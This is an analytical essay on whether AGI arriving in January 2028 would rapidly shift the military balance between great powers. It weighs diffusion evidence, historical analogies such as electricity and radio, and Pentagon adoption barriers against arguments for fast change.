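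The nearest substitute is Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 forecasting questions. Unless otherwise specified, each question assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers something close to M, and its forecast was 30% in October 2025. Another question in the series, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (Metaculus, 2024), had a forecast of about 7%.

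The 30% forecast would be a poor choice for P(M|A), although the five-year window matches the 60-month judgment in the test case. Only 34 people had forecast on the deterrence question, and it doesn't require AGI to arrive before 2030. Deterrence could also fail without giving any one state a decisive advantage, for example if two rivals could each disarm the other by striking first. The forecast does suggest that some forecasters take a large military effect seriously.

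### Evidence on how quickly AGI would spread

Without a survey, an estimate of P(M|A) has to rest on arguments about what happens between the arrival of AGI and its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues divide that period into stages. A capability first exists, then people build it into products and routines, and later its effects on productivity or national security become measurable. The test case counts time from when the capability first exists, but M depends on effects that come much later.

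The review also identifies the "cruxes" of the wider debate, meaning the specific questions on which different answers produce different forecasts. Whether present methods can reach AGI affects P(A). Two other cruxes mainly affect P(M|A). The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI-level capabilities would transform the economy and society, and the takeoff crux is how quickly AI would keep improving after reaching human level. The review uses the term "economic skeptics" for people who may accept short timelines but expect slow diffusion, which is the civilian counterpart of analyst 2's position.

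As evidence of slow diffusion, Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that American manufacturing gained from electricity only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Danish data showed that AI had minimal effects on the labor market through early 2024. In a controlled trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favored the great power that spread a technology most widely through its economy rather than the one that pioneered it.

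Proponents of rapid diffusion point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Their main argument, though, is that later systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own deployment. They add that commercial and military competition would push organizations to adopt AI quickly.

Some of this evidence no longer applies if we assume AGI. METR's trial measured tools that were often not good enough for the job, and AGI is good enough by definition. The Danish figures are also of little use, because they mostly concern early chatbots. Electricity is a better precedent, because much of the delay came from reorganizing factories around a technology that already worked. Unlike an electric motor, though, AGI could plan its own installation. ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence for rapid military adoption, since opening an account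 is much quicker than connecting new software to an air-defense network. Ding's argument is the most relevant to great powers, but it concerns revolutions that took decades and leaves open whether five years could be enough.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the diffusion crux step by step, and think it may take watching far more capable systems meet real barriers. No model with validated parameters yet links technical capability to social change, and they rate the robustness of economic impact forecasts as low. They want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, but their examples concern how timelines would change under different investments or diplomatic strategies. They also exclude comparisons of national AI capabilities, so their review does not cover the military balance. The review gathers existing work and adds no new data.

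### What early arrival would reveal about the world

Learning that AGI had come early should change P(M|A) for someone who had always imagined it coming late. A gradualist who expects AGI in 2040 and has a settled view of what armies would do with it would be wrong to move the date to 2028 and change nothing else. AGI in 2028 would be evidence about how AI research works, and the world would have had twelve fewer years to prepare. Karger and colleagues make a similar point about their own scenarios. Worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap between forecasts for the two doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

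The evidence about research mostly counts against gradualism. Many forecasts of AGI by 2028 depend on AI taking over much of the work of improving AI. If AGI arrived that way, AI would probably keep improving AI afterward, and an army that had just begun to adopt one system might soon face a much stronger one. In July 2026, the median forecast of 357 people on Metaculus was that superintelligence would follow a weak form of AGI after 28 months, with a range from about 8 to 117 months. Twenty-eight months from the start of the test case is May 2030, which is after the 24-month judgment but more than two and a half years before the 60-month one.

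Early arrival does not guarantee that sequence. Some researchers whose work Sarma and colleagues review expect superintelligence to come a decade or more after AI can fully automate research, because limited hardware, limited data or diminishing returns would slow progress. If each advance is harder to find than the last, automating more research might also only keep progress at its old pace.

An early AGI would leave less time to prepare, which mostly supports gradualism. An AGI that appeared in January 2028 would have only the robots, missile factories and networked weapons that people had built by then. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected slow effects for a similar reason. They noted that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Government would be less ready as well. The Federation of American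 Scientists reports that panelists at the Capitol roundtable thought the United States lacked the institutional capacity to respond to more general and autonomous AI.

However, unprepared institutions both help and hurt the case for gradual change. They would delay the leading state's use of AGI, but also its rival's defenses. A rival that had spent the 2030s isolating its command networks and hiding its missiles would be harder to disarm than one that faced AGI in 2028 having done neither.

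The two effects can offset each other, as in another example with invented numbers. This one considers the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage within 60 months of AGI, whenever AGI arrives. Early arrival doubles the chance that progress stays fast afterward, but the shortage of robots and factories reduces what the leader can do whether or not it does.

| Case | Chance that progress stays fast | Decisive advantage if fast | Decisive advantage if slow | Overall |
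|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2040 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 15.0% |
| AGI in 2028, shortage halves the leader's chances | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 12.5% |
| AGI in 2028, shortage cuts them by a fifth | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 20.0% |

Without the shortage, the figure for 2028 would be 25%. The shortage would therefore have to cut the leader's chances by at least 40% for early AGI to be no more dangerous to the balance than late AGI.

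Whether it would cut them that much depends on how much a decisive advantage would rest on cyberattacks rather than on interceptors and sensors, which have to be manufactured.

The chance that progress stays fast is easier to study in advance. Useful evidence would include the share of AI research done by AI systems, and whether models improve faster as that share rises. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is an early sign that they do, but it covers a period before AGI, when human researchers still do part of the work.

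## Finding hidden assumptions about AGI's date

An argument for slow military change can depend on AGI arriving late without mentioning AGI. For example, "Commanders won't trust software that makes things up" is a reason to expect slow change only until software is as dependable as a good professional. Readers can look for such assumptions by adding "AGI arrived in January 2028" to the argument and checking whether its reasons still make sense.

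### Three questions about a gradualist claim

With that sentence added, ask:

1. Does the claim rest on what present systems cannot do?
2. Does it measure delay by how long people took to learn earlier technologies?
3. Does it need years for institutions or rivals to adjust?

A claim that rests on the limits of present systems holds only if AGI arrives late. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, far below what most forecasters now say. Lindsay also holds that judgment in war, including the choice of goals and values, will stay human because computers don't care about anything. If this means that machines cannot judge well, anyone who assumes AGI must reject it, since judging is cognitive work. If it means that governments will insist on choosing their own war aims, it could be true whenever AGI arrives, but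 those governments could still let AGI plan the campaign.

The claim that military change will be slow because people need time to learn new technology holds only while AI is a tool that people must learn to use. An air force that buys a new radar has to wait while technicians learn to run it. AGI could do much of the technicians' desk work, and once one copy had learned the job, others could start with the same knowledge.

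Some gradualists point instead to how slowly machines have learned. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars needed more than two decades of feedback from real driving. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from AI needing much more data than people do. AGI would have closed most of that gap.

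A claim that relies on years of adjustment may assume a late date for AGI, depending on whether the adjustment comes before or after AGI arrives. The claim that a parliament would take three years after AGI arrives to change its law on autonomous weapons can hold whatever the date, but it only supports a delay of three years. The claim that rivals will have hidden their missiles and isolated their command networks by the time anyone builds AGI depends on a late date, because that work takes years and AGI in 2028 would leave very few.

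Some claims pass all three questions. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, argued in an interview with Rodriguez that logistics limit physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. An army with AGI would still have to move fuel and shells. Another is that radio waves barely penetrate seawater, which makes undersea drones hard to command. The physics holds whenever AGI arrives, but the military conclusion is less secure, since undersea communication is one of the problems people would probably try to solve with AGI, as Horowitz told ChinaTalk.

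Most published arguments contain several claims, so it helps to split them up first. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* reports estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. It says pilots often fail because of integration problems or because the product doesn't fit the problem. Some presumably also failed because the software wasn't good enough, which AGI would fix, while others failed because nobody connected the software to the right data, which could happen with AGI too. The figures don't separate these causes, so we can't use them to predict how many pilots would fail in 2028.

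### Electricity and the time people take to learn

The most detailed historical argument for slow change compares AI with electricity. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe treat both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, come to be used almost everywhere, and need changes in other technologies before they have their full effect. They expect such technologies to affect military power over decades, through many scattered applications and higher industrial output.

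In their account, the delay occurs because people have to invent complementary technologies, reorganize their work and acquire new skills. Factories, for example, needed better machine tools before they could give each machine its own electric motor. American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after major advances such as the dynamo and the light bulb.

Armed forces were slow to adopt radio too. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have begun integrating radio in 1899 but took another 15 years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while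 a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Ding and Dafoe contrast submarines with electrification. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia stayed fairly close to Britain in submarines despite falling far behind in military electrification, because submarines needed a small group of specialists while electrification needed a broad industrial base.

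Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timeline, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. Most of the military effect would then come long after the 60-month window.

Ding and Dafoe developed the argument in *Engines of Power* before modern AI assistants. Their preprint appeared in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the journal dates their last revision to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were mostly writing about AI that people had to build into each application. They do name autonomy as one way some AI differs from electricity, and warn that the comparison may not fully apply.

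AGI could do part of its own adapting, which would weaken some parts of the mechanism more than others. The skills shortage would shrink most. An army with AGI and enough computing power would no longer have to outbid private companies for every software engineer, although it would still need people to install cables and repair antennas. AGI could also design many of the complementary inventions, but somebody would have to build and test them. It might not make reorganization easier. Naval officers resisted radio to protect their authority, and better radios might have made them resist harder. A system that gives good tactical advice could threaten a captain's authority more than a telegraph did.

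An invented example shows why the mixture of causes matters. Suppose a change would normally take 15 years: eight for training and design, then four for approval, then three for construction. If AGI cuts training and design by 90%, the total falls to 0.8 + 4 + 3 = 7.8 years, and the change still misses the end of 2032 in the test case. If a frightened government also cuts approval to one year, the total falls to 4.8 years and the change finishes just in time. AGI accounts for most of the time saved in both cases, but the approval time determines whether the change finishes within 60 months.

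The AI Futures Project thinks fitting AI into existing work is close to trivial, because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. This is good evidence that people need little training to use a humanlike assistant, but weaker evidence about how easily organizations can reorganize around it, since a doctor can check a treatment plan with ChatGPT without the hospital changing how it runs.

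A defender of the electricity comparison could argue that the slow process of change starts over in 2028. Ding and Dafoe allow for this, since they treat the transistor as the start of a new trajectory, separate from electricity's. But the new process would take as long as electricity's did only if people still had to do most of the learning.

The length of the delay was uncertain even without AGI. A footnote in *Engines of power* mentions evidence that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner than the last. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) also compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, yet Ding and Dafoe list it among works predicting that AI would substantially transform military power within 10 to 20 years. The two works' dates are more than a decade apart, even though they use almost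 the same analogy.

The theory is also about change across a whole force. A narrower use of AGI, such as breaking into a rival's command network, might spread more like the submarine than like electricity. But that comparison does little to support the fast-change view, because even submarines took about 13 years.

Ding later applied the same reasoning to national policy in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), which contrasts a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years with a "diffusion marathon". In an interview excerpted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said the marathon takes decades. The contrast leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives early and the marathon follows. In that case, the important question is how much of the work of diffusion AGI could do for people.

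### A breakthrough is not adoption

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, raised two objections to the idea that AGI will inherently transform war, but only one is about military effect.

He doubts the test case's assumption that AGI will arrive at a single moment. He suggests people could still be arguing about AGI 15 years from now, partly because they stop calling something AI once they know how to do it. But we can't infer from this what would happen after a system met the definition, even if the exact date were somewhat arbitrary.

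Smooth progress can also be fast. The AI Futures Project agrees that its forecasts contain no sudden jump, but compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Smooth progress toward AGI might help armed forces prepare by letting them practice with weaker systems, but only if it took long enough for them to do so.

Horowitz's other objection is that a technical breakthrough does not guarantee government adoption. He worries that American companies could lead the world in AI while the government lags because of its bureaucracy, its budgeting and the relationship between the president and Congress. None of these obstacles depends on AI being weak, so the objection still holds if we assume AGI.

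Two forecasts in the interview use the same year, 2040, for different reasons. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, reported that Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. AGI in 2028 would remove much of the basis for that forecast, because it depends on the technology. Horowitz replied that militaries are probably underestimating how fast AI will advance. But he could imagine bureaucracy and budgets preventing the United States from fielding more autonomous aircraft before 2040, even if the AI was good enough and manufacturing had improved. AGI in 2028 would do little to weaken this second forecast.

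Horowitz based his view of how long a new aircraft takes partly on how people design and manufacture weapons today, and AGI could change the design work a great deal. The budget is harder to speed up. Horowitz said that even in the best of times, two years pass between a service's decision to invest in a technology and the arrival of the money. A service that chose an AGI program on 1 January 2028 would normally be able to start paying for it in early 2030, just after the 24-month judgment but almost three years before the 60-month one.

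The Pentagon can sometimes move money faster. Under its Replicator initiative, it shifted about 0.05% of the defense budget to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems, but doing so took more than 40 briefings to Congress. AGI could write every briefing paper, but officials would still have to persuade the legislators. How much a crisis would shorten this process is a question about adoption, and Horowitz's own theory of why some militaries adopt innovations before others is relevant to it.

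Slow adoption also does not guarantee a stable balance of power. Horowitz worries that China might reach the same breakthroughs later but adopt them faster. If so, Washington's delay would help shift the balance, so his objection is a reason to expect gradual change in great-power relations only if both governments are slow to adopt AI.

He is also unsure what AGI would discover. He grants that instant access to "10,000 Einsteins" who never tired would lead to many breakthroughs, perhaps in materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries for laser weapons, or sensors that find submarines. But it is hard to predict which would come when. This uncertainty exists whenever AGI arrives, and it should make both camps less confident, because a sensor that reliably found submarines could threaten a nuclear deterrent, while a better battery probably would not.

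### What past disappointments can show

A third kind of argument appeals to history. In *The Case for Caution* (2025), Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official, describes a "graveyard" of American military revolutions and concludes that the armed forces should not yet reorganize around AI.

The oldest example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to define the next war, so it replaced its regiments with divisions of five battle groups designed to disperse and survive. The groups proved too small for prolonged combat, and their command posts were too fragmented to direct units on the move. In the 1990s, believers in a "revolution in military affairs" expected links between sensors and weapons to change everything known about warfare. Precision weapons worked, but the armed forces had to scrap early concepts and doctrine built on them. Then,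 in the early 2000s, the Army began redesigning itself for Future Combat Systems, a vision of automated and unmanned formations. The technology never matured, and the canceled program cost tens of billions of dollars.

These cases went wrong for different reasons. Future Combat Systems failed because its technology did not work. If we assume AGI exists, the AI itself would not fail that way, though the vehicles around it still could. Tactical nuclear weapons worked, but political leaders could not use them and the Army misjudged how to fight with them. Precision weapons also worked, but planners drew the wrong doctrine from them. An army with AGI could repeat either mistake, so these two cases remain relevant in 2028.

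To draw a base rate from such a record, we need to separate the chance that a promised technology works from the chance that it transforms war if it does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers had promised that ten technologies would transform war, that two worked as described, and that one of those two changed the military balance. The base rate would be 1 in 10 for all the promised technologies, but 1 in 2 for those that worked. Someone who grants AGI should start from the second figure, because they have already assumed that the technology works.

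Plummer's list can't show how often new military technologies disappoint, because it collects disappointments and leaves out technologies such as radar. Only two of its cases clearly involve technology that worked, and both were much less general than AGI. The record does show fairly well that officers are poor at guessing how to organize around a new technology, which is a reason to expect false starts after AGI arrives. But a power could reorganize badly and still gain on a rival that was doing worse.

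The Pentomic case is also uncertain evidence about speed. Plummer says the transformation took nearly a decade and blames the Pentagon's budgeting process. But Horowitz says that Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, invented that process, so it cannot have slowed the Army in the 1950s.

Plummer's argument about AI itself mostly depends on AGI arriving late. Plummer cites language models that confidently invent facts and a test in which marines hid from an autonomous system's sensors by advancing in a cardboard box. Plummer would accept reorganization once AI was reliable, mature and decisive in combat, and AGI might be reliable and mature. Plummer also points out that most of the Pentagon's computing runs on separate service networks and mainframes from the 1970s, an obstacle that would remain even if AGI arrived early.

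The AI Futures Project compares the wider disagreement to one about COVID-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who reasoned that most of the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right, but the group also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded, so one famous case can't show which way of reasoning is better. After AGI arrives, it would be more useful to check whether armed forces' use of it keeps doubling.

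### The same check on fast-change claims

Arguments for fast change can also hide assumptions, usually in the word "AGI". A simple check is to replace "AGI" with "software that does a skilled employee's desk work" and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the argument also depends on something else, which may arrive later than that software.

Arguments about AGI often assume superintelligence as well. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but two sentences later he says the free world's survival is at stake in the race to AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The two statements fit together only if superintelligence follows AGI quickly enough for the leader to keep its lead. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, begins with OpenAI announcing preliminary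 AGI in late 2026 and presents AGI as the ultimate asymmetric weapon, exceeding even nuclear precedents. AGI that only gave an army a large supply of competent office workers would be valuable, but it wouldn't obviously be a weapon of that kind.

Arguments for fast military change also often assume robots. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the assumptions behind the view that states should race to build AGI. One is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as enough superiority for complete world domination. The usual reasoning is that AGI would automate most or all labor and so greatly speed up economic and technological progress, and that the resulting economic superiority would become military superiority. Yet their definition of AGI covers only cognitive abilities, so automating "most or all labor" also requires machines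 that can do physical work. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would supply these machines, but the argument then needs a separate timetable for the factories. Since more robots would be available if AGI arrived later, a claim of fast change that relies on them can even depend on a late date.

The remaining assumption is that governments will give AGI money, data and authority as soon as it is useful. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control the most decisive early engagements of wars beyond 2030, and that any military that insists on human supervision will lose. Even if such militaries would lose, it does not follow that governments will hand control to AI, because they sometimes keep policies that would lead to defeat, especially before a war has exposed them. The AI Futures Project is more explicit about this step and expects AI companies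 to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. This answers the objection only by assuming that superintelligence already exists. The project also concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require new robots and refitted factories.

The same group argues that the boldest adopters set the pace. This is more plausible between states than within a single state. If China gave AGI wide authority and the United States did not, China's choice could matter a great deal. But one enthusiastic brigade cannot change the military balance if the fleet, the air force and the treasury wait to adopt AGI.

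| Claim | What it assumes about the date | If AGI arrives in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is too brittle to reorganize around (Plummer) | AGI is late | Loses most of its support |
| Machines cannot exercise judgment in war (Lindsay) | AGI is very late or never comes | Contradicts the assumption |
| AI's military effects could take until the 2050s (Ding and Dafoe) | AI remains a tool that people must absorb | Skills delay shrinks; reorganization and construction remain |
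| A breakthrough is not adoption (Horowitz, in ChinaTalk) | Nothing | Holds, for a length of time still to be judged |
| Logistics limit physical war (Scharre, in Rodriguez) | Nothing | Holds, but not for cyberattacks |
| Controlling AGI first brings world domination (a view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine) | Superintelligence or capable robots follow soon | Depends on when they arrive |
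| Forces that keep humans in control will lose (Small Wars Journal) | Some state hands over control by the early 2030s | Depends on what governments allow |

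## Testing the adoption argument

Horowitz's point that a technical breakthrough is not government adoption would still be true if AGI arrived in January 2028. But it supports a forecast only if we know roughly how long adoption would take. A two-month delay would hardly affect the balance between great powers, while a ten-year delay would extend past both dates in the test case.

His adoption-capacity theory explains why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting long before others. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of his book on the theory, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can adapt its recruiting, training or operations to it. States short of money tend to look for a substitute, such as an alliance. Fewer states adopt an innovation that requires a lot of reorganization.

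For AGI, money is probably a smaller obstacle than reorganization. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, puts Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon at $200 million, about 0.02% of the roughly $1 trillion that Congress appropriated for defense in 2026. Scharre, in the interview with Rodriguez, put AI at about 1% of the US defense budget. The cost would grow if a military wanted thousands of copies of an AGI on classified computers. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, which Congress had not approved by August 2026. But Scharre also called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition" between organizational cultures, and Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects that effective military uses of AI could require considerable organizational change.

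The theory is better at predicting who will adopt first than how many months adoption will take, partly because organizational capacity is hard to measure. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a proxy for its flexibility, and critics replied that size would have been a better proxy. Estimates of the delay therefore have to come from particular cases.

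### Evidence of delay

Steckler's August 2026 paper, which draws on interviews and the author's own Army service, is the best recent collection of such cases. Steckler chose the examples to illustrate barriers, so they can't be used to estimate an average delay. The paper's case study, autonomous drones, is also among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt, and Steckler accepts that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale. The paper is also about the AI of 2026, which still produces false information and which soldiers have good reason to distrust.

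Four of the paper's eight barriers mainly concern willingness and permission: culture, bureaucracy, politics and oversight. (Testing also holds up adoption, but much of the delay comes from physical trials.)

The Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how culture can keep a failing method in use. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental Army unit paired drones with Apaches, and its commander said this raised its mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an aging drone that it chose because it was familiar and compatible with the Apache. The pairing soon proved useless in combat, and some units left their Shadows at home, but the Army kept the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea. Steckler concludes that the military resists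 new methods but, once it has tried one, sticks to it whether or not it works.

Bureaucracy caused much of the shortfall in Replicator, the 2023 initiative that was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedure was a major cause. The program had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' money and had to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and then one office managed the Switchblade aircraft while another managed its munition. Weak manufacturing also contributed, so slow adoption doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

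Political obstacles come from people the Pentagon cannot command. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on something better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Oversight is a separate obstacle that slows the use of weapons the military already has. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The wait grew even as the technology improved, because commanders and lawyers wanted more care.

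Steckler's most memorable example is an Army fitness test, which involves no advanced technology. The Army began developing a new test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. Steckler argues that if that takes twelve years, changing how the military fights will be even harder.

### Evidence of speed

The same paper contains the best evidence against a long delay. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision, which picks out objects in images, raised the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting program, has mainly used this older kind of AI. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude to it raised the rate to 5,000. Maven had been in development since 2017, so the early gains took years, but the last fivefold increase came from adding a new model to a system people already used. Maven has also spread,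 replacing "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Once AGI arrives, a force with a system like Maven could perhaps switch to the new model in much the same way. That would let the force quickly start using AGI for intelligence and planning, though not in units that have no such system.

Faster targeting did not win the war with Iran. Steckler points out that the bombing struggled to produce good strategic or even operational results, much as the number of sorties over Vietnam was a poor measure of success there. One likely reason is that something other than finding targets was limiting the campaign, such as aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Some 13,000 strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 targets that Maven could process, although the two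 numbers count different things. This supports gradualism in general but not the adoption argument, since the United States adopted the tool quickly and still gained little from it strategically.

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now take as little as two weeks. Two weeks is the best case, so comparing it with the old average exaggerates the change, but even a typical time of two months would be a large improvement. Ukraine cut its approval times without AGI, partly because the drones are cheap and mostly have human pilots. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A defense ministry could not take the same approach to an AGI with access to its command networks, because a failure there could do much more harm than the loss of a drone.

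### Work that AGI could do and decisions that it could not make

Each of these barriers involves both work and decisions. By definition, AGI could do nearly all of the desk work, such as writing contracts, but that ability would not give it the authority to sign them.

| Barrier | Work AGI could do | What it would still need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Design exercises, tutor officers, analyze failed trials honestly | Commanders willing to use it and to admit failures |
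| Bureaucracy | Write requirements and contracts, compare products, coordinate offices | Signatures, and permission to skip or abolish a step |
| Politics | Prepare budgets, briefings and draft laws | Votes in the legislature and some public consent |
| Oversight | Check each proposed strike against law and orders | A commander's approval, and rules that allow its use |

The Pentagon has started to hand some of this work to AI. In October 2026 it announced a pilot program in which AI will help manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memo behind the program attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures.

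How much time AGI would save depends on how much of the delay is work that AGI could do. The fitness test took four years of research before the pilot in 2017, five more years of adjustment before the Army made it official in 2022, and another three years of revision, during which Congress got involved. If AGI had cut the research to nothing, eight years would have remained. AGI would have helped with the later stages too, but much of that time went to logistical problems in units and disagreements about the standard. However, nobody expected the fitness test to decide a war, so the Army had no reason to hurry. That makes the example a poor guide to how quickly an army would adopt AGI in a tense rivalry.

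Replicator is a better guide because its leaders did want to hurry. An AGI could have compared every available drone, warned the committee about the Switchblade's price, and kept the two program offices working from the same plan. Only leaders could have given Replicator its own budget and taken the choice away from the services, though an AGI might have shown them early on that they needed to do both.

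The division between work and decisions can shift. If a general takes six weeks to approve a plan because the staff spends five of those weeks preparing it, AGI could cut the wait to about a week without taking any authority from the general. A defense secretary could also let an AGI approve small purchases. Politics may speed up less, because everyone else would have AGI too. A contractor that lost a bid or a legislator protecting a factory could produce expert objections as easily as the Pentagon could answer them.

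Human approval of strikes may slow a campaign less than it seems. Suppose an AGI prepared files on 5,000 targets a day and a person spent five minutes on each. The reviews would take about 417 hours a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. At an hour per target, they would take 625 people. A large headquarters could staff either. The harder problem is whether five minutes with an AI-written file amounts to human judgment. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Steckler describes as loose by design, so a government could greatly speed up approvals without changing the policy. It could also slow them down after a disaster. The US military is already investigating an airstrike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

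Access may be a more ordinary obstacle. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one US official's estimate that 20 minutes' work at home with a paid Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems. It also reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, did not let the official build AI agents, connect other software or use the portal inside an email inbox. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, but it shows how a military could have AGI on its network and get only a small part of the benefit. People imposed these restrictions, so a more capable model would not remove them.

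Getting a new model onto the portal takes months rather than years. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported in June that ChatGPT was expected in early July. It arrived with Grok on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. That delay of about eight weeks would use up only a twelfth of the 24-month window.

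### Would fear of a rival's AGI remove the barriers?

Steckler expects a total war with a peer to weaken all four barriers, but not at the same speed. Political resistance would be among the first to go, and bureaucracy would speed up too, as it did when the United States created the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Military culture would take longer to change, because leaders would cling to familiar weapons until they saw the results. Ukrainian commanders at first resisted even the small piloted drones their army now depends on. Some oversight would remain, since Steckler does not expect governments to take the approval of lethal force away from military leaders soon.

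A smaller war may not be enough to speed up military change. Roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and units had urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, but the vehicles were delayed by several years and hundreds died as a result. The Army and Marine Corps also took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine. The danger was obvious in both wars, but the survival of the United States was not at stake.

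A rival's AGI might threaten a state's survival, but it would look very different from an invasion. Ukraine's leaders changed their minds while they were losing territory. Steckler expects American resistance to military AI to collapse, especially if an enemy is visibly using AI to threaten Americans. An AGI in a Chinese data center would not be a visible threat, and its owners would have good reasons to keep it secret.

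Horowitz doubts that rivals would find out in time. In ChinaTalk, he argued against the idea that a state would attack a competitor close to AGI, noting that this idea assumes timely intelligence about the competitor's progress. The same doubt applies here, because leaders can't panic about a system they don't know exists. But they would need much less certainty to reform procurement than to start a war, so strong suspicion might be enough. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China already runs non-public models, which leaves outsiders unsure how large the gap is.

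The state that was behind would be more frightened, but it might have no AGI to adopt. The leader would be under less pressure and could carry on with its usual budget disputes. This mismatch matters less if both states reach AGI within a few months of each other, since each would then have AGI and a reason to adopt it.

Official urgency in peacetime has had mixed results so far. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly now outweighed those of moving imperfectly. The Pentagon has since merged some innovation offices and abolished its notoriously slow system for approving weapons requirements. But The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy. Some of the reforms could also cause new delays. Steckler warns that companies may not know what to build without the old requirements system, and that the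 Pentagon has lost about 8% of its civilian staff, leaving fewer people to do the work.

When leaders recognize the danger could matter as much as how strongly they react. Suppose they take 12 months after AGI arrives to become convinced of the danger and another six to remove most of the barriers (both numbers are invented). They would have only six months of fast adoption before the end of 2029, but 42 months before the end of 2032. If they became convinced only after losing a battle, they might remove the barriers too late.

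### Who would control the AGI

The discussion so far has assumed that someone would be willing to give the armed forces an AGI, and that the armed forces would then decide whether to use it. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a company and a government may disagree on the terms of supply.

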